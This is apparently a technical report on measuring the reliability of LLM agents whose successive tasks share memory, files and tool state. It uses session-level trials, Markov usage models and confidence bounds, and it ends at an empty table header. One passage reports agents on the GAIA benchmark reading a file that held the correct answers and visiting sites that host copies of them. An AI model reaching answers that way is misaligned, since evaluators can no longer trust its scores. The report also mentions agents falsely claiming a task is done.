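# Reliability Models for AI Agents Whose Successive Tasks Depend on One Another

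## Reliability when one task affects the next

Reliability engineering is the study of how likely a product is to work without failing for a stated time under stated conditions. It developed from work on radar sets and vacuum tubes in the Second World War, and engineers later extended it to software. Its simplest method is to run the product many times, count the failures, and assume that, as with coin tosses, no result affects the next.

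That assumption fits AI agents poorly. An agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM), a system trained to generate text, carries out work by calling tools, for example to query a database, edit a file or send an email. What the agent wrote, saved or changed during one task is often still there when the next begins, and can make that next task more or less likely to succeed.

### Reliability and the operational profile

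The American National Standards Institute defines software reliability as the probability of failure-free operation "for a specified period of time in a specified environment". A period of time suits a controller that runs all day better than an LLM, which acts only when someone gives it something to do. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, therefore count tasks instead of hours. A task is one piece of work that ends in a success or a failure, and the n-task reliability is the probability that the next n tasks all succeed. One minus the reliability for a single task is the failure probability per task, which safety engineers call the probability of failure on demand.

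The "specified environment" matters as much as the number of tasks. Engineers describe it with an operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the tasks and conditions that the system meets in actual use. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example in which GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. A user who sends nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second would see about 87% correct answers, while a user with the opposite mix would see about 59%. A reliability figure therefore has no clear meaning without an operational profile.

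Someone must also decide what counts as a failure. Zhao separates a failure from the judgement about it, since a human reviewer or an automatic checker can miss a wrong answer or reject a good one. The invoice example below assumes these judgements are always correct.

### The ordinary calculation

A trial is the unit that the statistics count as one observation. Here one trial is one task, though an assessor can also choose a longer unit, as the next section explains. Trials are independent when the outcome of one does not change the probabilities for another. If every task succeeds with probability p and the tasks are independent, the probabilities multiply:

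n-task reliability = p × p × … × p = pⁿ

An agent that succeeds on 98% of tasks has a 67% chance of completing 20 in a row and a 36% chance of completing 50. Raising p to 99% lifts the first figure to 82%. The formula also runs backwards. The number of tasks at which the chance of an unbroken run falls to some level s is

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance (s = 0.5), this gives about 34 tasks at p = 0.98, 69 at 0.99 and 693 at 0.999. Halving the failure rate roughly doubles the expected length of the run. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this relation for the steps inside a single task, where a step is one action such as a lookup or a tool call. Its stated assumptions are that accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and that the model never corrects an error. In the paper's experiments, however, accuracy fell as the run went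 on.

The formula pⁿ still holds for tasks of unequal difficulty if each new invoice comes at random from the operational profile, because the easy and hard invoices average out into a single p. It stops holding when something carries over from one invoice to the next, so that a failure on the seventh changes the odds on the eighth.

The usual way to prevent this is to reset the system to a known starting condition before each trial. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues assume such a reset, with each task run in a new chat session that has no memory of earlier ones, as in most benchmark testing. They exclude agents whose tasks depend on one another through memory or tool use, which they say need "stateful reliability models".

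Long before LLMs, software reliability researchers found that failures cluster when successive inputs pass through the same failure-prone region of a program. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, expect similar clustering within a session, which is a series of tasks an LLM performs without its context or memory being reset.

### What an agent carries from one task to the next

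"State" means everything that carries over from one task to the next and can affect later success. An agent stores state in several places, and starting a new chat session clears only one of them.

| Kind of state | What it is | In an agent that processes invoices | What a reset requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context window | The text that the model reads each time it acts: instructions, earlier exchanges, tool results | The last dozen invoices and the agent's remarks on them | A new session |
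| Stored notes | Text that the agent saves outside the model and reads again later | "This supplier quotes prices without tax" | Deleting or restoring the notes |
| Files | Documents, code or spreadsheets that the agent edits | A spreadsheet of account codes | Restoring the earlier versions |
| Tools and databases | Records, queues, permissions and logins in other systems | The supplier list and the payment ledger | Restoring each outside system, where that is possible |

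Other people and programs can alter the last two kinds while the agent is idle. Zhao notes that tools and external services can change even when the underlying model stays the same.

### How tasks become linked

One task affects the next most directly when the agent reuses an error. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied agents that look up records of similar past tasks and treat them as examples to follow. The more similar the old and new tasks were, the more similar their outputs were. This is useful when the old record is right, but when it is wrong, the agent tends to copy the mistake and may then save the result as another bad example.

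The effect on performance could be large. On 2,392 questions about hospital records, an agent running on GPT-4o-mini answered 16.9% correctly with a fixed memory of 100 records. Accuracy fell to 13.0% when the agent saved everything it did, and rose to 38.9% when it saved only results that matched the known answers. The three policies ranked in the same order for a driving agent. But an agent that classified network attacks scored 60 to 63% under every policy, so how much an agent's saved work affects its later performance depends a good deal on the task.

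Notes can also become unreliable when they are based on correct solutions. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, took 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved every time without notes. They had a model write lessons from the correct solutions and revise them after each puzzle. Accuracy on the same 19 puzzles fell to about 54%. It did not fall when the model wrote its lessons in one pass over the whole set, which suggests that the repeated rewriting caused the drop. Nineteen puzzles is a small set, but accuracy also fell on a set of 33 puzzles, from an average of 58.5% without notes to 38.5% after ten rounds of revision, across ten repeat runs.

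Such notes can be hard to get rid of. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a loop in which a faulty rule shapes the agent's actions, a record of those actions goes into memory, and the agent later draws the same rule from that record. Deleting the rule leaves the record in place, so the agent can draw the rule again. The paper's evidence for the full loop is an association between earlier and later rules, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

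Some of the failures that appear to be caused by an agent's memory are due to chance. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved three times out of three without memory. An LLM judge traced 52% of the failures to a stored item that the agent had followed, and found no link to memory in the rest. When the researchers reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks that it had usually solved before.

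A second link is the build-up of context, which gives the model more text to read before each action as a session goes on. Sinha and colleagues isolated the effect with a simple exercise in which the model repeatedly looks up a word's number in a list and adds it to a running total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones to control how many were wrong. Even with a perfect history, the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models they tested did worse at step 100 than at the start, so length alone lowered accuracy. Errors in the history lowered it further. Models with more than 200 billion parameters showed almost no effect from length over 100 steps, but errors in the history still made them less accurate.

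Findings differ on whether earlier errors affect later answers. Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering were not affected by earlier errors, even when the entire history was wrong. However, *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier wrong answers can steer a model away from answers it was initially confident in. In its tests, GPT-4.1's accuracy on a problem in a clean context almost completely failed to predict its accuracy after two wrong answers (a rank correlation of 0.13). For Gemini 2.5 Pro the correlation was 0.73, so the problems it did best on were largely the same in both conditions. These correlations do not show how far accuracy fell.

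The effect also depends on the kind of task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that accuracy held steady on a counter that only goes up by one, even in models from the same Qwen3 range that lost track of the running total. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a long session makes every agent less reliable, or that a newer model is immune.

The third link between tasks is the state of the world outside the model. Suppose an agent creates a duplicate entry for a supplier while processing one invoice. It may match the supplier's next invoice to the wrong entry, even though it now reasons correctly and its context and notes contain no errors. Clearing its memory would not help, because the error is in the database. Zhao gives this as one reason why agents need more modelling than chat services do, and regards a full reliability framework for agents as future work.

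Stored experience can also help later tasks. In the study by Lee and colleagues, average performance over eight sets of tasks rose from 79.5 without memory to 90.2 with a system that let the agent check each stored lesson against the original record. Because they built the memory beforehand and froze it during testing, the result does not show how success rates would change over a long run in which the agent keeps adding to its notes. Helpful memory breaks independence just as harmful memory does, because a good note that makes the next ten tasks easier links their outcomes.

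### A two-state picture

To include such links in a calculation, an assessor needs a model of how the state changes. The simplest is a Markov chain, in which a system moves at random among a set of states and the chance of each move depends only on its current state. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues apply this idea to LLM sessions by treating the current state as a summary of everything that has happened so far.

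The rest of this report uses an invented example in which a company uses an agent to enter invoices into its accounts. An invoice counts as a success if the agent enters the supplier, amount and account code correctly. The agent keeps a file of notes about suppliers and tax rules. The file is contaminated if it contains a wrong rule that the agent will follow, and clean otherwise. After each invoice, the agent updates the file and may introduce a wrong rule or correct one.

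| Notes at the start of an invoice | Chance that the invoice succeeds | Chance that the notes are clean for the next invoice | Chance that they are contaminated for the next invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Contaminated | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

The two figures of 0.98 in the first row are separate quantities that happen to be equal. The notes change in the same way whether or not the invoice succeeded, so failures in this example result from bad notes and never cause them. Similarly, the notes in the puzzle experiment went wrong even though every solution fed into them was correct.

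The notes stay clean for 50 invoices on average and, once contaminated, stay contaminated for ten, so over a long period they are clean five-sixths of the time. In a typical run of 600 invoices, the agent handles 500 with clean notes and 100 with contaminated notes. Contamination follows 2% of the 500, and a repair follows 10% of the 100. Each therefore happens ten times, which keeps the long-run share of clean notes steady.

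The same count gives the success rate. The agent fails on about ten of the 500 invoices it handles with clean notes and on about 40 of the other 100. That makes about 50 failures in 600, so the agent succeeds on about 91.7% of invoices in the long run. But four-fifths of the failures occur in one-sixth of the work, and they come in clusters.

The agent starts each invoice with the notes left from the previous one, so the chance that 20 invoices in a row all succeed can't be calculated from the overall success rate of 91.7% alone. Raising that rate to the 20th power gives about 18%, but this assumes that the notes are chosen independently before each invoice.

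## Choosing the trial: a task, a session or a whole trajectory

An assessor can measure the chance that 20 invoices in a row succeed without knowing anything about the agent's notes. The assessor gives the agent 20 invoices, restores everything it has changed, gives it another 20, and counts the sessions with no failures. In the invoice example, about 49% of sessions would pass if each began with clean notes. A reader can check this from the table by tracking, invoice by invoice, the chance that nothing has failed yet. Multiplying the overall success rate gave 18%, which is much too low, mainly because clustered failures leave more sessions with no failures.

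The trial is now the session. Invoices within a session still affect one another, but each session contributes a single result, so the analysis doesn't have to model those effects. Only the sessions have to be independent of each other. The same reasoning applies to any trajectory, whether it contains one long task or 20 short ones. A trajectory is the full ordered record of a run from a defined starting state to a defined end.

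### Safety software with internal memory

Engineers met this problem before AI agents existed. Strigini and Littlewood (1997) wrote *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* for suppliers of the European Space Agency, whose control programs read their sensors repeatedly and keep some of the earlier values. Statistical testing means drawing test cases at random from the operational profile. One set of readings is a poor test case for such a program, because its response also depends on earlier readings. Strigini and Littlewood therefore treat the whole sequence of readings as one input. If a program reads two variables in each of 100 cycles, one test consists of 200 numbers, which they picture as a trajectory through the space of possible inputs.

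They give several reasons why one failure makes another more likely. The failure may have corrupted the program's internal variables, the computer may be overloaded, or the inputs may have drifted into a region that the program handles badly. An engineer could try to remove these causes by clearing the memory and drawing each set of readings separately, but the tests would then no longer resemble real operation, in which readings follow from one another. They advise picking a stretch of operation long enough to be independent of the next in actual use. For a spacecraft, this might be a whole mission or, if the phases are independent, one phase.

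Nuclear engineers test protection systems this way. These systems shut a reactor down when its instruments show signs of an accident. *Reliability estimation from appropriate testing of plant protection software* (May, Hughes and Lunn, 1995) studied how to estimate their reliability from tests. One demand on such a system is one simulated accident, during which temperature, pressure and other readings change over time. In 2017, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a test of this kind, in which an automated platform fed each case to a digital control system and monitored it for the shutdown signal.

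*A conservative confidence bound for the probability of failure on demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2020) explains why these demands can count as independent. A protection system is normally reset after it shuts the reactor down, so its software starts from the same initial state in every accident. The system at Britain's Sizewell B power station was tested on 5,000 simulated demands to support a claim that its failure probability was no more than 1 in 1,000, at 99% confidence. The University of Bristol's *Statistical testing validates new protection software for nuclear power stations* reports a plan for 50,000 tests at a newer station, Hinkley Point C.

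Bishop and Povyakalo also list the assumptions that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, attaches to this kind of testing:

- The test cases have the same distribution as real demands.
- The runs are independent with respect to the cause of a failure.
- Some mechanism detects any failure that occurs.
- There are more than 100 tests.
- None of the tests fails.

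A reactor protection system can meet these conditions fairly well, because it should respond to every simulated accident by shutting down the reactor, and a reset returns the software to its initial state. An AI agent's tasks rarely have such a clear right answer, and its state is harder to reset. Even for reactors, the University of Bristol researchers attributed the difficulty to simulating the accidents and defining tests that amount to random samples, rather than to the statistics.

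### Rules for an agent's trial

An assessor who adopts this method has to write down where a run starts, where it ends and what counts as a failure in between. In Zhao's example, a company with a service that answers customers' billing questions would accept a version only if the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of a serious failure per conversation is below 2.5%. The bound is roughly the highest failure probability that is still plausible after the tests.

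One trial is one conversation about a new billing dispute. It ends when the customer gets an adequate answer, is transferred to a person or gives up, or when the conversation reaches a preset length limit. Serious failures include giving materially wrong advice, disclosing private account information and falsely reporting that the dispute is resolved. The company clears the context between conversations and records anything they still share, such as a customer or an incident.

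In Zhao's hypothetical result, the estimated failure probability is 1.8% but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the company does not accept the service. The true rate may still be below the limit, but there is too little evidence to tell. Twelve failures in 667 independent conversations would give similar figures. At the same observed rate, the company would need about 1,500 conversations to bring the bound under 2.5%.

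Zhao's service cannot change anything in a customer's account, so a conversation has few lasting effects. Agents are harder to assess, and Zhao suggests that their trial may have to be a complete "mission trajectory" with explicit rules for ending and resetting it. The operational profile would have to cover the available tools, the agent's permissions and when people intervene. The assessor would also have to examine the agent's intermediate actions, because an agent can cause damage and still give a correct answer.

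For the invoice agent, the rules might look like this:

| Decision | Possible rule |
|---|---|
| Start state | A new session, with the notes, account codes, supplier list and payment ledger as they stood on a chosen date |
| End of the run | After 20 invoices, or earlier if the agent stops or reaches a two-hour limit |
| Abandoned run | Counts as a failure |
| Escalation to a person | Counts as a success if the invoice really needed a person, and otherwise as a failure |
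| Harmful side effect | Counts as a failure if the agent pays, deletes or alters anything outside its task, even if all 20 entries are correct |
| Reset list | Notes, files, supplier list, ledger, queued payments and logins |

The rule for counting abandoned runs can decide the result. Suppose the agent completes 294 of 300 sessions without an error and reaches the time limit in the other six. If the assessor discards those six as invalid, the upper bound on the failure probability is about 1%. If they count as failures, it is about 3.9%. The assessor should therefore choose the rule before the first run, when nobody knows which choice would make the agent look more reliable.

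The start state must also match real use. If the company never restores the notes in practice, sessions that begin with clean notes measure a success rate its staff will not experience. Strigini and Littlewood describe an alternative in which the tester sets the program's memory to values that imitate an earlier period of operation. For the invoice agent, five-sixths of the test sessions would then begin with clean notes and one-sixth with contaminated ones, matching the long-run shares. About 42% of sessions would succeed, compared with 49% if all began with clean notes.

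### How many failure-free sessions are enough

Suppose that each session fails with probability q and that the sessions are independent. The chance that N sessions all succeed is then (1 − q)ᴺ. After N sessions without a failure, the assessor looks for the value of q at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

Any failure probability above q would have produced a clean record even less often, so the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that the true value is no higher than q. Bishop and Povyakalo give the general form, which replaces 0.05 with one minus the chosen confidence level.

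| Claim about a 20-invoice session, at 95% confidence | Sessions needed if none fails | Invoices in those sessions | Sessions needed if exactly one fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails less than 5% of the time | 59 | 1,180 | 93 |
| Fails less than 2.5% of the time | 119 | 2,380 | 188 |
| Fails less than 1% of the time | 299 | 5,980 | 473 |

The invoice agent would soon fail such a test, since about half of its sessions contain a failure. For an agent like this, the assessor can report an ordinary confidence interval. If 49 of 100 sessions succeed, the 95% interval for the session success rate is about 39% to 59%.

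Even an agent whose sessions fail 1% of the time has only a 55% chance of completing 59 without a failure, so an assessor who expects to confirm a 5% limit may prefer a longer test that allows a few failures. The assessor has to choose the test before starting it. If the assessor plans 59 sessions, sees one fail and then extends the test to 93, the agent gets a second chance to pass, and the real confidence falls from 95% to about 92.5%. A 59-session test would also fall short of the 100 runs that IEC 61508 assumes.

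If developers change the agent's instructions after a failure, the earlier sessions are evidence about a different agent. Bishop and Povyakalo describe a strict rule for reactor software, under which engineers fix the fault and restart the whole series of tests.

If the 5,980 invoices in the last row were independent, their success would support a failure probability below 0.05% per invoice. Without that assumption, the 299 clean sessions support only a limit of 1% per invoice, which is 20 times higher, because in the worst case a rare bad session could spoil all 20 of its invoices. For a claim about a whole session, both calculations give the same limit of about 1%. Using the session as the trial therefore weakens the result only if the company wants to know about single invoices.

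The claim also applies only to sessions of the tested length. If the agent is fully reset between two sessions, the probability that both succeed is the product of their individual success probabilities. A single session of 40 invoices has no reset in the middle, so it needs its own test.

### When sessions still affect one another

Stored memory can make sessions depend on one another again. Suppose the assessor in the invoice example opens a new session for each batch of 20 invoices but forgets to restore the notes file. A second session would then succeed about 47% of the time after a successful first session and about 38% of the time after a failed one. With the notes restored, it would succeed 49% of the time in either case.

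Tools and outside systems can link sessions that run at the same time. If 300 sessions share one supplier list, a duplicate entry from one of them can mislead the rest. If 40 of them run while the accounting system is down for an afternoon, all 40 failures have the same cause. Giving each session its own copy of the supplier list would keep one session's duplicate entry from affecting the others, but it would not help with an outage at the company that hosts the model. The assessor should therefore also spread the sessions over time and record when each one ran.

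Reusing tasks causes a problem when they differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent always fails on 5% of the tasks in the operational profile and always succeeds on the rest. The assessor draws 30 tasks and runs each one ten times with a full reset. The chance that the 30 tasks include no difficult ones is 21%. In that case all 300 runs succeed, and the formula appears to support a failure probability below 1% when the true figure is 5%. The repeats add almost no evidence because the assessor has still drawn only 30 tasks. With 300 separately drawn tasks, the chance of missing every difficult one would be about two in ten million.

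Strigini and Littlewood warn of a similar error when testers run a few very long sequences. If some missions have a high failure rate and others a low one, a handful may all be of the same kind by chance. They conclude that positive correlation between test results generally makes the estimated failure probability too optimistic.

A complete reset is not always practical. Strigini and Littlewood discuss a telephone exchange, where each call alters the records that later calls use. Setting up a realistic state for every test would take too long, so testers may treat calls far apart in time as independent, reasoning that most effects of a call soon disappear. This can be reasonable, but it is an assumption about how the exchange works. Testers can check parts of it by experiment, or by inspecting the design to confirm that each call's effects on a given record disappear when the call ends.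 A similar argument might justify not resetting an agent's search tool, but it would hardly justify not resetting its notes, which are meant to influence later tasks. If doubt remains, the assessor can account for it in the bound, as Salako and Zhao (2022) do with methods described in a later section.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Benchmarks often run an agent several times on the same task and report either pass^k, the probability that all k runs succeed, or pass@k, the probability that at least one does. A company that lets an agent work unattended cares more about pass^k. If the agent can try several times and a reliable check picks out a correct result, pass@k is closer to what the company needs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) notes that the usual interpretation of both figures assumes the runs are independent and equally likely to succeed.

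That assumption may hold for repeated runs of one task but fail for the benchmark as a whole. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of the tasks and 64% of the time on the other half, for an average success rate of 82%. The table compares its results over five runs with those of an agent that succeeds 82% of the time on every task.

| | Half the tasks at 100%, half at 64% | Every task at 82% |
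|---|---|---|
| pass^5 (all five runs succeed) | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| pass@5 (at least one succeeds) | 0.997 | 0.9998 |

The mixed agent does better on pass^5 because it always passes its easy tasks on all five runs. It does slightly worse on pass@5 because its failures tend to fall on the same tasks. It is 16 times as likely to fail five runs in a row, although the difference in pass@5 looks small in the table.

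The same holds for any condition that the k runs share, such as the task, the day or the state of a tool. Let P be the success probability under those shared conditions, and let E denote an average over them. If the runs are independent once the conditions are fixed, then

pass^k = E[Pᵏ] ≥ (E[P])ᵏ

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − P)ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − E[P])ᵏ

For a given average success rate, shared conditions raise pass^k and lower pass@k. In the extreme case, an agent succeeds at everything on 82% of days and fails at everything on the rest. If all five runs take place on the same day, both figures are 0.82. These effects need not hold if the runs influence one another directly. For instance, an agent that saves a lesson after a failed run may fail once and then succeed four times.

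Pass^k can be much higher than n-task reliability, though the two are easily confused. The mixed agent has a pass^5 of 0.55, but its chance of completing five different tasks, drawn at random with a full reset before each, is 0.82⁵, or 0.37. The chance is lower because each new draw can bring up a hard task, whereas an easy task stays easy when it is repeated. A high pass^k therefore doesn't show that an agent will get through a long and varied list of tasks. It also leaves out anything the agent carries over from one task to the next, because each run starts afresh.

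Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* uses repeated whole runs to evaluate 15 agents on two benchmarks, with models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for all of them. It also scores how consistently an agent succeeds or fails on each task, using the formula (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 1 if every run succeeds or every run fails, and 0 if half succeed. Two agents have the same consistency score of 0.69, although one succeeds on 66.5% of its work and the other on 27.6%.

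The score also depends on the number of runs. If an agent's true success rate on a task is 50%, five independent runs give a score of 0.2 on average, because a small number of runs rarely splits evenly. Princeton uses the formula to describe the runs it observed, which is reasonable, but the result is not a measure of the agent's long-run consistency.

Princeton's researchers also found a fault in the starting conditions of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. The agent could open a directory containing the file with the correct answer, and it often went to websites that host copies of the answers. The researchers removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites of this kind. A reset would not have revealed either problem, because the same answers would have been available before every run. The conditions fixed at the start therefore have to include what the agent can access,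 as well as what it remembers.

### Where in the session the failures occur

A single result per session does not show when failures happened. In the invoice example, the chance of failure rises from 2% on the first invoice to about 8% on the twentieth, because the notes have had more time to become unreliable. An agent with no memory that had a 3.5% chance of failure on every invoice would complete about 49% of its 20-invoice sessions without a failure, the same as the agent with notes. A test that counts only whole sessions would therefore give both agents about the same score.

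The company would still want to know which agent it has. The agent with notes makes about 1.2 errors per session on average, while the agent without memory makes 0.7, because contaminated notes tend to spoil several invoices in a row. Restoring the notes after every fifth invoice would help only the first agent.

Strigini and Littlewood allow a test run to stop at the first failure, which saves time but would hide the difference in the number of errors. It is better to let the agent finish the session and record each invoice's outcome in order, even if only the session's overall result goes into the bound.

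## Collecting task sequences that resemble real use

Keeping outcomes in order is of little use if the tasks arrive in an unrealistic order. The simplest operational profile lists only how often each kind of task occurs. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues illustrate the limits of such a list with a coding assistant whose work is 70% writing new code and 30% debugging. These percentages can be the same whether users debug each piece of code as soon as they have it or leave the debugging for one long stretch. If earlier work affects later tasks, the two habits can lead to different failure rates.

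### The same mix in two different orders

To describe the order, an assessor can give the probability that each kind of task follows each other kind. Let a be the chance that a user moves from generation to debugging after a task, and b the chance of moving back. Over a long period the moves in the two directions balance, so

share of debugging = a / (a + b)

Any pair of probabilities in which a is three-sevenths of b gives 30% debugging in the long run. Poore and Trammell (1999) note in *Application of Statistical Science to Testing and Evaluating Software Intensive Systems* that many sets of such probabilities share the same long-run mix.

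Suppose generation succeeds 98% of the time. Debugging succeeds 95% of the time after a generation task, but only 80% after another debugging task, because the context has filled with old error messages. The table compares two users with a tester who draws every task at random from the 70/30 mix.

| In 1,000 tasks (700 generation, 300 debugging) | User who debugs as they go | Tester's random draws | User who debugs in blocks |
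|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of moving from generation to debugging | 36% | 30% | 6% |
| Chance of moving back | 84% | 70% | 14% |
| Average length of a debugging stretch | 1.2 tasks | 1.4 tasks | 7.1 tasks |
| Debugging tasks that follow generation | 252 | 210 | 42 |
| Debugging tasks that follow debugging | 48 | 90 | 258 |
| Expected failures | 36.2 | 42.5 | 67.7 |
| Chance that 20 tasks in a row succeed, starting with generation | 49% | 44% | 41% |

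The first user moves to debugging after 36% of 700 generation tasks and back after 84% of 300 debugging tasks. That is 252 moves each way, so the mix stays at 70/30. The second user makes 42 moves each way. Generation accounts for 14 failures in every column, and debugging accounts for the rest. For the second user, 5% of 42 debugging tasks and 20% of the other 258 fail, for a total of 53.7 debugging failures.

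The tester's estimate is too pessimistic for the first user and much too optimistic for the second. More random draws would not correct either error, because they would only make the estimate more precise for the wrong task order.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues' model assumes that each new task is drawn independently from the profile. To build their test sessions, they ran all of one benchmark and then all of another in a single conversation, and they do not present these sessions as natural use. They also shuffled the recorded outcomes to see how much the order affected their estimates, but an assessor who wants to know how the agent would perform if the tasks came in a different order has to run them again.

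### Markov usage models

In *A Markov Chain Model for Statistical Software Testing*, Whittaker and Thomason (1994) objected to drawing every test input from one fixed distribution, because what a user does next depends on what the program has just done. They modelled the user with a Markov chain whose states are situations the user can see, such as a menu with the cursor on the third item. These states are separate from the agent's state, which includes notes and files that the user may never see.

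Building and using such a chain takes four steps:

1. List the states of use, including a start and an end. Whittaker and Thomason's example is a menu with five items, where the tester needs to know which item the cursor is on and whether the user has opened a project. That makes ten states, plus a few for the other screens.
2. Draw the possible moves between them.
3. Give each move a probability by counting how often users made it in logs of an earlier version. Without logs, treat every move out of a state as equally likely.
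4. Walk through the chain at random from start to end. Each walk is one test case.

Before running any tests, the tester can calculate that a walk through the menu has 20 inputs on average, and that it takes about 12 walks to visit every state and 36 to use every move.

Logs often contain less information about order than about frequency. In the table above, the user who debugs in blocks returns to generation only 42 times in 1,000 tasks. This gives a 95% interval of about 10% to 18% for the chance of returning to generation after a debugging task, so the average debugging stretch could be about six to ten tasks long.

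Each move depends only on the present state, so the assessor has to split "debugging" into two states if users behave differently after two debugging tasks than after one. Poore and Trammell recommend this but warn that the number of states grows. They also suggest keeping separate probabilities for different groups of users, and using a range when the exact figure is unknown. To find the states, they point to a method by Prowell for working systematically through the possible sequences of inputs.

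A single Markov chain becomes unwieldy when an agent serves several people at once while also running scheduled jobs. *Using Markov chain usage models to test complex systems* proposes generating test cases from several simple chains and then combining them.

Whittaker and Thomason also provide a way to check whether the finished tests resemble the intended use. They build a second chain from the moves that actually occurred during testing and measure its distance from the first:

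D = Σᵢ πᵢ Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log₂(pᵢⱼ / p̂ᵢⱼ)

Here πᵢ is the long-run share of time in state i, pᵢⱼ is the intended probability of moving from i to j, and p̂ᵢⱼ is the share observed in the tests. D is zero only if the two chains match. For the user who debugs in blocks, a very long test with random draws would give a D of about 0.48, even though the mix of tasks is right. Comparing only the task frequencies would give zero and miss the difference in task order.

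Testers sometimes want walks that differ from real use. *Automated Statistical Testing and Certification of a Reliable Model-Coupling Server* (2025), which applies the method to scientific software, lists weighted and coverage-based sampling as alternatives to random sampling. These reach rare situations sooner, but the raw failure rate then no longer estimates the rate in use. The assessor can correct it by weighting each result, though Zhao notes that weighting cannot make up for situations the tests left out. A session's weight is a product with one factor per move, so when sessions are long, a few results can dominate the estimate.

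The same work checks after every input whether the output is right and whether the system is in the correct state. The second check matters even more for an agent that keeps notes. *A Simpler and More Direct Derivation of System Reliability*, by Lin, Xue and Song, turns the results for individual moves into a reliability figure for the whole system. For an agent with memory, however, the reliability of a move also depends on the notes, and their effect needs a separate model.

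### When a failure changes the next request

Users react to what the agent does. Someone who receives broken code will probably ask for a repair next, or may give up. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge this feedback but leave it out of their model. Whittaker and Thomason's classical method also omits it. When a program fails without crashing, their test goes on to the next input in the planned walk, as if the user had not noticed the failure.

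When an assessor tests a new agent on logs from an old one, the mix of tasks depends partly on how often the old agent failed. Suppose the next request is for debugging 24% of the time after a success and 84% of the time after a failure. The old agent failed on 4% of generation tasks and 24% of debugging tasks. At these rates, 30% of the tasks in the log are debugging, and the old agent failed on 10% of all tasks.

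| Agent | Generation failures | Debugging failures | Debugging share in live use | Failure rate on the old log | Failure rate in live use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 4% | 24% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| New agent, half as error-prone | 2% | 12% | 27% | 5.0% | 4.7% |
| New agent, twice as error-prone | 8% | 48% | 38% | 20% | 23% |

The log slightly understates the better agent's reliability and overstates the worse agent's. The overstatement is larger and more dangerous because each failure leads to more of the tasks at which the agent is weakest. An assessor can account for this effect by splitting each state of use according to whether the last task succeeded, provided the logs contain both the outcomes and the requests that followed.

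### Replay, simulated users and live samples

Replaying a log takes little effort and gives every version of the agent the same tasks, so it is good for comparing versions. Its weaknesses are the wrong mix of tasks and later messages that may not fit what the new agent did. For example, the log may contain a request to fix the second function when the new agent wrote only one.

A simulated user, usually another LLM instructed to play a customer, can respond to what the agent did. Several benchmarks use one, including τ-bench, in which an agent uses tools and follows company rules while serving simulated customers. But the simulator becomes part of the test conditions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) points out that the simulator controls when the agent receives information and sometimes takes its own actions.

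*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same 165 τ-bench tasks, using the same agent. The simulators gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong. These differences can change how often the agent succeeds, and they are a particular problem here because simulators are supposed to provide the reactions to failure that logs cannot.

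Simulated users can bias an agent's score in either direction. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for τ-bench's retail tasks. Simulated users made the agent look worse than it was on hard tasks and better than it was on moderately difficult ones. They represented speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English least accurately. An assessor therefore cannot correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed number of points from the agent's score.

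Live samples avoid these problems, since real users choose the tasks and react to the results. But they are slow to collect, and any failures affect real customers. Rare tasks may hardly appear. Zhao also warns that user feedback is selective, so complaints alone are a poor measure of failure.

The assessor should also sample whole sessions directly, rather than picking tasks at random and keeping the sessions they came from. If half of all sessions contain five tasks and half contain 35, picking by task would select a long session 87.5% of the time. If failures become more common as a session goes on, this would misstate the failure rate of a typical session.

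These methods work best together. The assessor can estimate a usage chain from live sessions, have many simulated users follow it, and then test a smaller group of people to see whether failures and reactions to them occur at rates similar to those in the simulation.

### Outages, stale data and rate limits

The conditions of use also include faults in the tools, which test environments often leave out. For example, an accounting system may be down, return last week's supplier list, or refuse further requests because the agent has made too many.

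*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) deliberately adds faults. The benchmark has 20 tasks in scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online shopping, and success is measured by checking the final records. The test program introduces faults at random before tool calls, affecting 17.5% of calls at the setting used. The faults include timeouts, rate limits, incomplete replies, changed data formats and stale data. Gupta also varied the wording of the tasks, for instance by paraphrasing them, adding irrelevant details or inserting a correction halfway through.

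Gupta tested two models that are now old, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, in two agent designs. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and acting, and a Reflexion agent also reviews its own failures. Of the 1,280 runs, 960 were in the main experiment, split evenly between the models, and the other 320 compared types of fault.

| Condition | Success rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|
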